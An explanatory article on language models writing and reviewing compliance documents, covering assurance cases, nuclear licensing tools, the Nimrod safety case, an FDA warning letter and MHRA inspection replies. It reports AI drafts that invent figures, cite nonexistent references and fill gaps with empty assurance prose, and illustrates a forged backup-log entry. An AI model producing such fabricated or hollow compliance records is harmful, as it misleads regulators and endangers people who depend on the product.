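# Language models reviewing compliance documents that language models helped write

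## What is a compliance document meant to prove, and what does a reviewer add?

A compliance document is meant to show that a product, process or organisation meets a law, standard or safety requirement. Aircraft makers, drug manufacturers, suppliers of hospital software and firms that store other companies' data all write them. Outside readers include regulators deciding whether to let a product onto the market, auditors, and customers about to sign a contract. These readers usually cannot spend a year in the factory or server room, so they rely on the document.

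Language models now help write compliance documents and also review them. These models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that continue whatever writing they receive. The model that helps draft a compliance document is the author model, and the model that assesses it is the reviewer model. When both are used, the value of the review depends on what the document had to prove and how much of that anyone can check by reading it.

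### The main kinds of document

The assurance case has the most explicit reasoning of any kind of compliance document. Engineers use it for aircraft, railways and other systems that can kill people. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body, defines it in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) as a "reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, for believing that a system will work as intended in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that the system is acceptably safe.

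The EU's AI Act requires a company to draw up technical documentation before it sells a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applicants or assesses credit. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 11*, this documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and give the authorities the information they need to judge that for themselves. The minimum contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, are mostly descriptions of the system's purpose, design choices, training data and arrangements for human oversight. They also include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Unlike a description, a signed test log should exist only if someone ran a test. These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone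 systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Drug manufacturing relies on procedures, which tell staff what to do, and records, which show what they did. The US rule in FindLaw's *Written procedures; deviations* requires staff to follow the written procedures, document the work as they do it, and record and justify any departure. Every batch gets its own record. The eCFR's *Batch production and control records* requires it to include dates, the particular machines used, the weights of the ingredients, laboratory results, the actual yield as a percentage of the theoretical yield, and the names of those who performed and checked each significant step. If automated equipment performs the step, the record must still name the person who checked it.

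Manufacturers also write to regulators when something has gone wrong. If investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) see conditions that may break the law, they give the company a list of observations, called a Form 483, at the end of the inspection. The company then has 15 business days to send a substantive reply, as FDA Law Blog's *Don’t Just Say “We’ll Fix It”* explains, though the law does not strictly require one. In March 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what goes wrong in these replies. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Responding to Form 483 Observations* (2026) quotes the agency's complaints: missing data, "excessive amounts of data", and failure to get at the root cause. The complaint about excess is relevant here because a language model can produce many pages with little effort. Law360's *FDA Guidance May Move Goalposts for Form 483 Responses* notes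 that the FDA wants corrective plans it can measure and verify, and that companies can expect a later inspection to check whether they carried them out.

Companies that sell online services usually give their customers' security teams a SOC 2 report. The report contains an independent accounting firm's opinion on the company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as availability and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months, so the accountants have to sample the tickets, logs and access lists that the controls produce.

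### Claim, argument and evidence

All of these documents make a claim, give reasons for believing it, and cite facts that support those reasons. Assurance cases just make these parts explicit.

A payroll company might claim to its customers that it restores and tests its backups every quarter. This claim matters because a backup that nobody has restored may be unreadable when the company needs it. The argument for the claim is that the company did a restore in each of the last four quarters, which amounts to "every quarter". The claim rests on an evidence record outside the argument, in this case the restoration log, where an engineer makes an entry after each test.

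The common way to draw this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) describes GSN as widely used in industry. Claims, which GSN calls goals, go in rectangles. The payroll company's top rectangle holds the claim about every quarter. Below it, a parallelogram called a "strategy" explains the reasoning step, which is to argue over each quarter in turn. The next level has four more rectangles, one per quarter. Each has a circle below it, called a "solution", with a label such as "Restoration log, second-quarter entry". An oval marked A can hold an assumption, such as that the test server behaves like the live one. A context box can specify that "backups" covers both the customer database and the document store.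 Arrows connect the shapes and may never form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

The circle in a GSN diagram contains only a reference to the log, so a reader can follow the whole diagram without opening the log. SCSC acknowledges that GSN documents an argument somebody asserts, and that drawing the argument does not make it true.

Now the log itself. Here is the entry for the second quarter:

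> 14 May 2026, 09:10 to 11:52. Restored customer database from the 13 May backup to test server R2. Expected 48,216,907 rows, found 48,216,907. Ran 40 sample queries; 39 matched, 1 failed (missing index), ticket 3371, fixed 15 May. J. Okafor; checked by M. Lind.

This is a good entry. The restore took place, and the entry is full of particulars that could have come out differently. It even includes a small failure. The third-quarter entry looks much the same:

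> 13 August 2026, 09:05 to 11:40. Restored customer database from the 12 August backup to test server R2. Expected 49,030,112 rows, found 49,030,112. Ran 40 sample queries; all matched. J. Okafor; checked by M. Lind.

Nobody restored anything on 13 August. The company had switched off server R2 in July, and someone filled in the entry because an audit was coming. It is a false entry, and nothing in its wording gives it away. In the fourth quarter the log has this:

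> The IT team completed restoration testing in line with the backup policy. Results were satisfactory and reflect our continuing commitment to resilience.

The fourth-quarter entry is empty assurance text. It may be true, but it would read the same whether or not the team had tested anything. It gives no date, machine or person for an auditor to follow up on. The August entry at least names a server that a suspicious auditor could check.

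### Three questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask whether the document is complete, whether its argument holds, and whether it accurately describes the real system. People use "review" for all three without distinguishing them, which causes a lot of confusion about automated review.

A reviewer checks completeness by comparing the document with a list, for example to see whether there are entries for all four quarters and whether each one contains what the policy asks for. SCSC recommends reviewing an assurance case in stages, and much of the early work is of this kind, such as finding the claims and looking for unsupported claims and for evidence with no apparent role. The standard, which dates from 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, suggests that software could do some of this work automatically.

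Judging whether the argument holds takes more thought, because even a perfect log may not prove the claim. If the claim covers both the customer database and the document store, but all four entries concern the database, the document store remains untested. SCSC lists this as a problem of coverage. If the company offers a quarterly management report as further proof, but a manager copied it from the log, the report adds no independent evidence, which is a problem of dependency. If the company changed its backup software in June, the May test concerns a system it no longer uses, so that evidence has lost its relevance.

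None of this catches the August entry, which is complete and supports the claim about the third quarter as well as a true entry would. To find the fault, somebody has to look at the server's records or ask Okafor. SCSC's review ends with a separate audit for this purpose, in which the reviewer checks that the cited evidence exists and supports the claims. Even that can stop too soon, because a log is also a piece of writing. An auditor who finds the August entry in the log and ticks the box has only checked one text against another. The auditor has to check the claim against something that the person making it did not write.

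Someone who reads only the text can tell whether a document is complete and whether its argument holds, but not whether it is true. The text can sometimes show that a document is false, though. The eCFR's *Production record review* requires a drug company's quality unit to review the records before it releases a batch and to investigate any unexplained discrepancy, including a yield above the set maximum. A reviewer can spot an impossible yield from the record alone. Consistent numbers prove much less, since someone who invents a record can make them agree. Judging the argument also requires knowledge from outside the document. SCSC warns that a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice that an inconvenient fact is missing.

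Regulators seem well aware of the limit, because they let reviewers do more than read. Where the AI Act involves a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale, that body starts with the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it can also demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if the company's do not satisfy it. It can access the training and test data where its task requires that, visit the premises where the company develops the system and, as a last resort, examine the trained model. So a reviewer adds a second reading by someone with reason to doubt, and sometimes an inspection of the system. A language model that receives only the document can supply only the second reading.

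### How a model drafts and how a model judges

To draft a compliance document, somebody gives the author model a template, the text of the requirement and whatever notes the company has. The model then writes a likely continuation, a word or part of a word at a time, where "likely" means resembling other documents of the kind. The model can summarise the restoration log if it has been given one. If it hasn't, it may point out the gap, but it can also make up an entry with a date, a row count and two surnames, because such entries look like that.

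Researchers have had models draft whole assurance cases, some from templates and some directly from the text of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Ikhwantri and Marijan compared drafts by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, with cases that people had written. In two datasets, the drafts had counterparts for 99% and 75% of the elements in the human-written cases. The links between elements agreed far less well, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The evidence is thin because the comparison included only seven human-written cases, GPT-4o added the links in a separate step after drafting, and the matching formula sets no minimum for how similar two elements must be. Still, the results suggest that a draft can contain the right elements and link them incorrectly.

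Models usually review documents through LLM-as-judge, the practice of prompting a large language model (LLM) to score or compare texts in place of a human assessor. The model receives the document, the criteria, and a prompt that sets its role and the form of its answer, and it returns a score with reasons. For the payroll company, the prompt might tell the model to act as an auditor, require each entry to give the date, the backup, the result and the people involved, and ask for a mark from 1 to 5. On those criteria, the May and August entries both deserve a 5, and a careful human who saw only the same document would also give the August entry a 5. The fourth-quarter entry deserves a 1, but only experiments can show whether reviewer models actually give it that mark.

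A real review prompt can be short. *CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model since superseded, to act as an expert safety analyst. It gave the model one claim at a time from an assurance case, with no description of the system, and asked for every defeater, meaning any reason or evidence that would undermine the claim. GPT-3.5 did well for a model of its age, but it struggled with objections to things the claim took for granted, such as whether a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider was monitoring the right signal.

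The reasons a reviewer model gives for its score are also generated text. If it writes that the log records a successful restore, it has read a log entry, but nobody has necessarily checked the server. A model with access to the backup system could query the server directly, but it would then be doing more than judging a document.

### Has any compliance happened?

In Hardian Health's *Can you use Gen AI to create your regulatory documentation?*, Ben Howes, the health technology consultancy's director of technology, supposes that machines write and audit all compliance documents, and asks, "has any compliance actually happened?"

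Howes argues that compliance has happened if AI is at least as good as human experts at every part of the work and the company has validated its tools for use in its quality system, as the international standard for medical device makers requires. In that case, the author has followed the rules and the auditor has looked for faults as well as anyone could. But Howes does not think these conditions have been met. The files that models produce describe processes the company does not follow, cite standards that do not exist, and contradict themselves from one document to the next. An auditor who simply pastes such a file into ChatGPT brings the same weaknesses to the review, on top of those already in the file.

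How far that second half still holds depends on the model, and models keep improving. The first half has a gap that better models would not close. Even if both models are excellent, the author model could write up the third quarter from the log, and the reviewer model could find the write-up complete and the argument sound, when nobody has restored the database. Howes later adds the missing condition that staff must actually follow the processes and the records must truthfully describe their doing so. With that condition, the "yes" is right, but it depends on what the staff did at least as much as on how well the models write and audit.

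If the payroll company had restored its database in August and written nothing down, it would have kept its promise but been unable to prove it. A drug manufacturer that kept no record would have broken the rule that staff document work as they do it, so in that industry a truthful record is itself part of complying. Howes points out that for medical devices, one person or company signs the declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the truth of the file, and an AI cannot take that responsibility. Someone who signs without checking whether server R2 was running in August is still responsible for the entry.

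## Where do language models already write and review these documents?

Regulators as well as companies now use language models. The FDA gave its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and by May 2026 had released Elsa 4.0 and a data platform called HALO. The US nuclear industry is worth following more closely because applicants and the regulator have both described their tools publicly, and a national laboratory has published the mistakes it found in a machine-written draft.

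### Why the nuclear industry wants faster paperwork

A company that wants to build a commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The application must explain what could go wrong at the plant and why the design keeps people safe. The Department of Energy (DOE) approves demonstration reactors separately and requires a safety analysis in a different format.

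The reactor company NuScale submitted an application with about two million pages of documentation, and the NRC spent more than 250,000 staff hours on it, according to Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. That is roughly 140 years of work for one person. Licensing NuScale's design took seven years and cost $500 million, according to Dave (2026) in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*. An executive order now gives the NRC 18 months to reach final decisions on applications, Axios reported in *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025).

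Several firms sell AI help with nuclear compliance and licensing. Atomic Canyon first helped the owners of existing reactors use AI for regulatory compliance, and in July 2025 it announced a plan with a national laboratory to automate parts of the review process, Axios reported. The reactor designer Westinghouse has trained a model on its own nuclear data and offers it as licensing support.

### Everstar's 208 pages

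In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Everstar's tool Gordian had produced 208 pages of NRC licensing text in one day. The department says a team of people typically takes four to six weeks to do the same task. This was a demonstration rather than a real licence application, because the text described a generic gas-cooled reactor that has not been built.

Experts had already written a preliminary safety analysis of this reactor in the DOE's format, and Gordian's task was to recast it in the NRC's. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the tool also had two other expert-written safety analyses from the Idaho site, the federal regulations and the NRC's document database. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the source documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes from them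 and cites them. Experts also wrote "skill modules", which are instructions for each step that set out what each section had to contain, required citations and included self-checks.

The comparison with four to six weeks therefore covers only writing time. The one day doesn't include the engineers' earlier analysis of the reactor or the expert check afterwards.

One expert checked the result for accuracy, missing information, consistency and grammar. In its announcement, the department praised the result's "quality, rigor, and depth". A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert had described it more modestly, as "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that people will go on to correct. The new text had gaps where the preliminary analysis did, but Gordian flagged missing and inconsistent information, which is much better than filling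 gaps with invented numbers.

The spokesperson also acknowledged a more troubling weakness, that Gordian did not always distinguish a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a plant normally runs its coolant at 650 to 700 degrees and must never let it pass 800. If a draft gives 700 as the safety limit, a reviewer who checks only that the number appears in the cited source will pass it. This kind of mistake is hard to reconcile with the department's description of Gordian's output as "computed and verified, not inferred".

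Gordian writes documents but doesn't review them, apart from its self-checks. The Department of Energy plans to add a reviewing model that would compare machine-written documents with NRC guidance and judge whether they are ready to submit. It is also developing a scoring scheme to give Gordian's work a confidence grade. The applicant would use the reviewing model before the regulator sees anything. The model could catch a missing section, but it couldn't show that the plant matches the text. A second comparison with NRC guidance also adds less than it might seem to, because NRC material already shapes the draft through the skill modules and the document database.

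The next phase is a pilot in a more secure computer environment, using approved safety analyses from companies willing to take part. The team also wants a formal working group with the NRC on AI-assisted licensing. It is also considering changing how people write the source documents, so that models can read and cite them properly.

### What Idaho found in a draft

Idaho National Laboratory, a DOE lab, has published a much more detailed account of a different tool. In the case study *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (February 2026), Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues used Microsoft software designed for writing permit applications to draft one chapter of a safety analysis. The chapter contained a general description of the plant and an overview of its safety case. The plant was DOME, a test facility at the laboratory that can host reactors producing up to 20 megawatts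 of heat, and the team assumed it would house a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor.

The Microsoft tool writes and reviews documents by dividing the work among "agents", each with its own instructions. One agent coordinates, and others search the sources, write the text or review it. On the laboratory's government cloud, the tool could use only GPT-4o, which was nearly two years old by then, so the same model wrote and checked the text.

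For one section, on the plant's major structures, the team gave the same prompt to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored all three drafts from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
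| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

These numbers come from a single section, and the case study does not name the raters, so the examples are more informative. The design document limits leakage from the sealed containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second at the test pressure. ChatGPT and Claude both gave that figure. The Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, which is nearly double and appears in none of the sources. Its sentence includes the phrase "leak-tight performance" and reads as well as a correct one would, so a reviewer has to open the design document to catch the error.

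The drafts also differed in how fully they described the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. ChatGPT left it out. The Microsoft tool wrote that the system monitors critical parameters and triggers a shutdown in abnormal conditions, which would be true of almost any reactor. Claude gave the signals that cause a shutdown and the parts that carry it out. But its text describes a system in which two out of four channels must agree, then lists only three channels, A, B and C. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, or it may come from the source documents. The case study quotes the passage as an example of good technical writing and gives it full marks without mentioning the discrepancy, which a careful reviewer would have asked about.

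Sinha Roy and colleagues also varied the tool's settings one at a time. One setting controls how closely a passage must match the request before the tool passes it to the model. At the usual 80%, the draft covered the expected structures and included details such as wind and snow loads. At 20%, it added decontamination facilities and secondary control centres, which many nuclear sites have but the source documents did not clearly support. At 100%, it stayed close to the sources but omitted the wind and snow loads. The amount of evidence behind a sentence therefore depended partly on a setting that readers of the finished document would not see.

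Nuclear safety analysts then read the chapter. It included boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor. It also gave an output of 600 megawatts, 30 times the maximum DOME can host, and one analyst guessed that the model had generalised from larger gas-cooled reactors. The chapter had few numbers and a lot of what the analysts called "fluffy" language. Some sections were empty assurance text that described what the section should contain without providing it. The chapter also contained scraps of the prompts, first-person remarks and pieces of conversation between the agents.

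The review agents should have removed those scraps. The software limited how many turns the agents could take, so it sometimes cut them off mid-conversation and printed what they had said. A separate function for validating the whole document did not work. The case study therefore shows that including a reviewer model guarantees very little, but it can't show how well a working one would have done.

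Some of the other faults arose because the search software couldn't read tables or images, the reactor was hypothetical, so several design values did not exist yet, and the team had written its prompts without the analysts' help. GPT-4o was also a large part of the problem, judging by how much better the newer models did on the one section all three wrote. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a current model would get wrong.

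### Where the 50% comes from

The analysts nevertheless thought the draft was a useful start, and estimated that it could halve the time needed to write the safety analysis. This was their judgement after reading the draft, and the team did not time anyone finishing it or writing the same chapter by hand. The case study states the estimate with more certainty in its conclusions, and at one point calls the halving "demonstrated".

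The laboratory had planned a tougher test. In a method first issued in September 2025, Sinha Roy and colleagues proposed comparing the machine-written version with DOME's approved safety analysis, section by section. Independent analysts would score the machine-written version against a checklist. DOE staff would then conduct a mock review using the criteria for real submissions, and the study would count as a success if the document met them. The case study used a newer template whose structure differs too much from the approved document's for that comparison, and its three evaluations did not include a mock review.

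The proposal's summary also includes a 50% figure, a projection that the laboratory's digital approach could cut both writing time and regulatory review by as much as half, but the paper contains no results. The laboratory issued a revised version on 18 March 2026, and eight days later the DOE repeated the claim in nearly the same words in its announcement about Everstar, crediting it to "a recent study". The estimate for writing is based on the opinion of some experienced analysts, and neither Idaho paper measured anything that supports the estimate for review.

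### Is writing part of the safety work?

In November 2025, Guerra and Khlaaf published a critique of these projects for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They mainly object that the projects rest on a misunderstanding of what a licence application is for. Licensing exists to ensure that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and the documents record that understanding. Working out why a plant is safe and comparing designs teaches engineers things they would not learn by approving a finished text.

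They also argue that a model can produce convincing text with small errors, and that human reviewers will miss some of them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output. They expect that checking thoroughly enough to overcome this bias would take more work than writing the document by hand. They cite a study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, and NASA researchers who found no good evidence that language models can generate sound safety arguments.

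The DOE answers that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the department intends to have AI tools write the drafts so that experts can spend their time refining and reviewing them. Both sides therefore expect experts to write less and review more, but they disagree about whether experts who mainly review will still understand the plant well enough.

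The objection about understanding has limited force in the Everstar test. People had written the original safety analysis, and the tool converted it to another format. Converting it by hand for a second agency would probably teach engineers little about their reactor. But in the longer term, the DOE also plans to have the same kind of tool generate preliminary safety analyses, which are the documents Gordian started from. The objection is much stronger there, because nobody may have done the thinking that the document is supposed to record.

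The Idaho case study provides inconclusive evidence about automation bias. The analysts objected to much of the draft, but we know only about the faults they found, many of which were glaring. The team didn't plant errors in the draft, so we can't tell how many the analysts missed. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but its drafts would also lack the leftover prompts and absurd power ratings that put a reader on guard.

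The Idaho analysts' estimate of the work involved conflicts with Guerra and Khlaaf's prediction. Neither is based on timing anyone working on a nuclear document, and the study of programmers used tools from early 2025. I would give slightly more weight to people who had an actual draft in front of them.

The critique's weakest argument is about accuracy. Guerra and Khlaaf note that GPT-4o and a Claude model of the time scored under 50% on a test of short factual questions, and contrast this with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems. The models they cite date from 2024 and answered the questions without source documents to search. The reliability of a plant's safety systems is also a different quantity from the share of questions a model answers correctly. Better models have already weakened this argument, but they don't affect the critique's argument about understanding.

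The AI Now Institute makes its recommendation on a separate page, *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

### What the regulator uses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) so far seems to use AI more to assist its staff than to make judgements. The agency's *How We Are Using AI* listed four uses in January 2026. Staff were using Microsoft's Copilot for routine office work and an internal chatbot, SimplifAI, to find information and generate text for licensing, oversight and other regulatory work. The other two tools, which would give staff access to more models, were still being developed or bought. The agency says it does not use AI as a substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation.

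Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, explained in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) that the list is short because the agency grouped many uses under a few headings, and that most were "still at a pilot stage". SimplifAI, which started in August 2025, runs on an OpenAI model and answers questions using the NRC's own documents instead of the web. Staff can choose whether to use it. A reviewer might ask it how the agency handled a similar design before, which would help with the review, but the reviewer would still make the judgment.

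Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists further uses that the NRC was introducing or developing in September 2025. They include reviewing applications to renew a reactor's licence or raise its power output, and reviewing new reactors that repeat an earlier design. Another is generating first drafts of documents, so models may write for the regulator too. The plan doesn't separate finished projects from unfinished ones, so it's unclear which of these reviews a model was already helping with.

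Sall said in June 2026 that AI was shortening the agency's reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. That may well be right, since searching decades of records by hand is slow. But a shorter review is an improvement only if it finds as many faults as the longer one did, and we can't judge that from the time saved.

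In its most recent statement, *Super Intelligence* (November 2026), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says artificial intelligence is "strengthening the review of complex license applications", but doesn't describe how. The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Models on both sides at once

Dave's group at Argonne National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory, proposes using AI agents as intermediaries between the NRC and applicants. Much of a licensing review consists of the NRC asking questions and the applicant answering them, through formal requests or audits. In May 2026, Dave presented an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and reported that 95% of these exchanges involved no issue that blocked the application. The agents would settle such exchanges,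 with a separate path for formal requests.

This is research, and the NRC has not adopted it. In his slides, Dave claims a 65% reduction in time and labour savings of up to 77%. He also gives a "current result" of 15 months and $28 million, against NuScale's seven years and $500 million. Cutting seven years to 15 months would be a reduction of about 82%, so the 65% must be measured from a different starting point. Until the group explains how it reached these figures, they are best read as goals.

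The 95% figure also needs careful interpretation, because people can classify an exchange as harmless once they have seen the answer, but the reviewer has to ask the question before knowing it. If the NRC asks how much a containment building leaks, the exchange is routine when the leakage is within the limit and serious when it is double the limit. An agent that settles the question from the applicant's documents will report leakage within the limit whenever that is what the documents show.

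## How can a well-written document prove nothing?

The fourth-quarter entry in the payroll company's log, that the IT team "completed restoration testing in line with the backup policy", is empty assurance text, meaning fluent compliance prose that would read the same whether or not the company had met the requirement. One way to recognise such text is to ask what the writer had to know. Anyone who has seen a few backup policies could write the fourth-quarter entry. The writer of the May entry had to either run the restore or invent a row count, a failed query and a ticket number. Someone could expose those inventions as lies, so making them up is much riskier than writing empty text.

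Every company has some of this prose, and most of it is harmless. Nobody relies on the paragraph about commitment to quality at the front of a manual, for example. Such prose does harm when it appears where evidence should be.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. The aerospace company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). The work took four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, and cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

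Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and ‘tick-box’ exercise". People who are already sure that an aircraft is safe will conclude that it is safe whatever the risk of fire, so the main conclusion of this safety case was as empty as the log entry.

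Unlike the other example, the Nimrod safety case was also full of errors, and a careful reader could have found many of them without inspecting an aircraft. It missed the main dangers despite having an independent adviser.

The Haddon-Cave inquiry found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. Lord Cullen, the judge who led an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, had described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk", according to Human Factors 101. On this view, much of a safety case's value comes from what people work out while writing it. Guerra and Khlaaf make the same argument about nuclear licensing.

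Haddon-Cave found problems with "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, not only the Nimrod's, and listed "bureaucratic length" first among them. In a later speech, Judiciary UK's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave recalled making 84 recommendations, many meant to clarify responsibility and simplify the process. The government accepted almost all of the recommendations.

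### What changes when good writing is free

The Nimrod safety case was nearly worthless, but it was not cheap. Before language models, a company that had not done the work still had to pay someone who knew what the paperwork should look like to write it. Some companies could not manage this, and their poor documents revealed that the work was missing. A model can now produce paperwork that looks right for almost nothing. This helps companies that skipped the work much more than honest companies, which already had something to report and mainly save time.

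Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this could matter. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that half of all firms comply with some rule. Before models, 90% of the compliant firms and 20% of the non-compliant firms can produce a file that convinces a reviewer. The chance that a firm with a convincing file complies is then

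(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82.

If models raise the two shares to 95% and 80%, the same calculation gives 0.54. An example with 1,000 firms, of which 500 comply, may be easier to follow.

| | Before models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant firms with a convincing file | 450 | 475 |
| Non-compliant firms with a convincing file | 100 | 400 |
| All convincing files | 550 | 875 |
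| Chance that a firm with a convincing file complies | 82% | 54% |

A reviewer who guessed without reading would put the chance at 50%, so the reviewer in the second column learns almost nothing from reading 875 good files. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' success rates, which falls from 4.5 (90% against 20%) to about 1.2 (95% against 80%). A ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the document provides no evidence.

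A file that fails to convince the reviewer still counts against a firm. Before language models, 50 compliant and 400 non-compliant firms submit such files, so a firm that fails review has an 11% chance of being compliant. With models, 25 compliant and 100 non-compliant firms fail, and the chance is 20%. But the reviewer now stops only 100 of the 500 non-compliant firms, down from 400.

If 90% of firms in an industry comply, a convincing file means a 98% chance of compliance before language models and 91% afterwards. The file then adds only about one percentage point to what a reviewer would assume without reading it, which is a danger that is easy to miss because 91% still sounds reassuring.

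The weakest assumption in this example is the 80%, because it depends on what convinces the reviewer. If good prose is enough, 80% may be too low. If the reviewer wants a dated test log with names in it, a firm that ran no tests has to forge one. Models make forgery easier too, but they don't remove the legal risk of lying to a regulator. The example also leaves out the benefit that reviewers will mistakenly reject fewer honest firms for writing badly or working in a second language.

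### A drug maker that did not know the rule

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products sold for shingles and genital herpes. FDA investigators inspected it over three days in October 2025. In April 2026 the agency sent the owner a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026).

The investigators had seen insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. The company had released finished drugs without testing them for microbes. It had also accepted its suppliers' certificates of analysis as proof without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable.

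The owner told the investigators that the company used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. US rules require a drug company's quality unit to approve or reject its specifications and procedures, and the FDA treated the failure to review the AI-generated documents as a separate violation.

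Purolea had also skipped process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The rules require this before a company distributes a drug. When the investigators pointed this out, the owner said that the AI agent had "never told" the company about the requirement.

The letter doesn't record what the owner had asked the agent. A good current model would very likely mention process validation if asked what a US drug maker has to do before it starts selling. If asked only to write a procedure for filling bottles, it might write a good one without mentioning validation. The agent let the owner produce all those documents without reading the regulations or hiring somebody who had. Doing either would probably have led the owner to the requirement.

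If Purolea starts making drugs again, the FDA wants an authorised person from the company's quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces. That will help only if the reviewer knows the rules better than the owner did, since nobody can notice that a document omits a requirement they have never heard of. The agency also advised hiring a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation.

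AI was not to blame for the state of the factory. Only a short passage of the long letter is about AI, and the insects and untested drugs would have been serious violations even if the company had written everything by hand. The case shows that a company can own a set of compliance documents without understanding what they are for, and that visiting a factory adds to what reviewers can learn from documents. Purolea's written reply after the inspection did not satisfy the FDA because it lacked supporting documentation and adequate evidence of corrections. By the time of the letter, the company had stopped production, but some of its products were still in date and on the market, and the FDA wanted to know how it would verify them.

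### Ninety pages that missed the point

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also asks companies to reply in writing when its inspectors find deficiencies. The agency reported in a blog post, *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (29 June 2026), that companies were using AI to draft these replies. "GXP" covers the good-practice rules for making, testing and distributing medicines.

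One reply ran to more than 90 pages and did not address the deficiencies the inspectors had found. The MHRA gives it as an example of replies that seem designed to mislead. Whether or not the company intended that, someone at the agency had to read the whole reply to discover that the answer was missing.

A separate case involved a serious deficiency that affected patient safety. The AI-generated reply contained inaccurate information and cited references that do not exist. To check it, staff had to analyse the agency's earlier guidance, and teams from several disciplines had to review the reply. Handling it took over 20 hours instead of around 4, so the company's serious failures took longer to resolve.

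The company saved itself some writing, but the regulator had to spend at least 16 hours of expert time on the result. If many replies are like this, careless machine drafting will give regulators a strong reason to have a model do the first reading. The post doesn't show how common the problem is, because it gives no total for replies written with AI, and inspectors have little reason to notice the good ones.

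The MHRA lists warning signs that nobody has checked a reply properly:

- false statements or references that do not exist
- generic language that does not suit the circumstances
- too little detail about the organisation
- regulations cited without an explanation of why they are relevant
- technical terms used inconsistently across submissions
- long replies that fail to deal with the subject

These are good signs of carelessness, but a company can remove several of them without changing anything in its factory. It can tell the model to be brief, use terms consistently and explain each citation, and use software to check that the references exist. Missing detail about the organisation is harder to fix, because the company has to supply the facts or make them up. A reply with none of the six signs may still come from a company that has corrected nothing.

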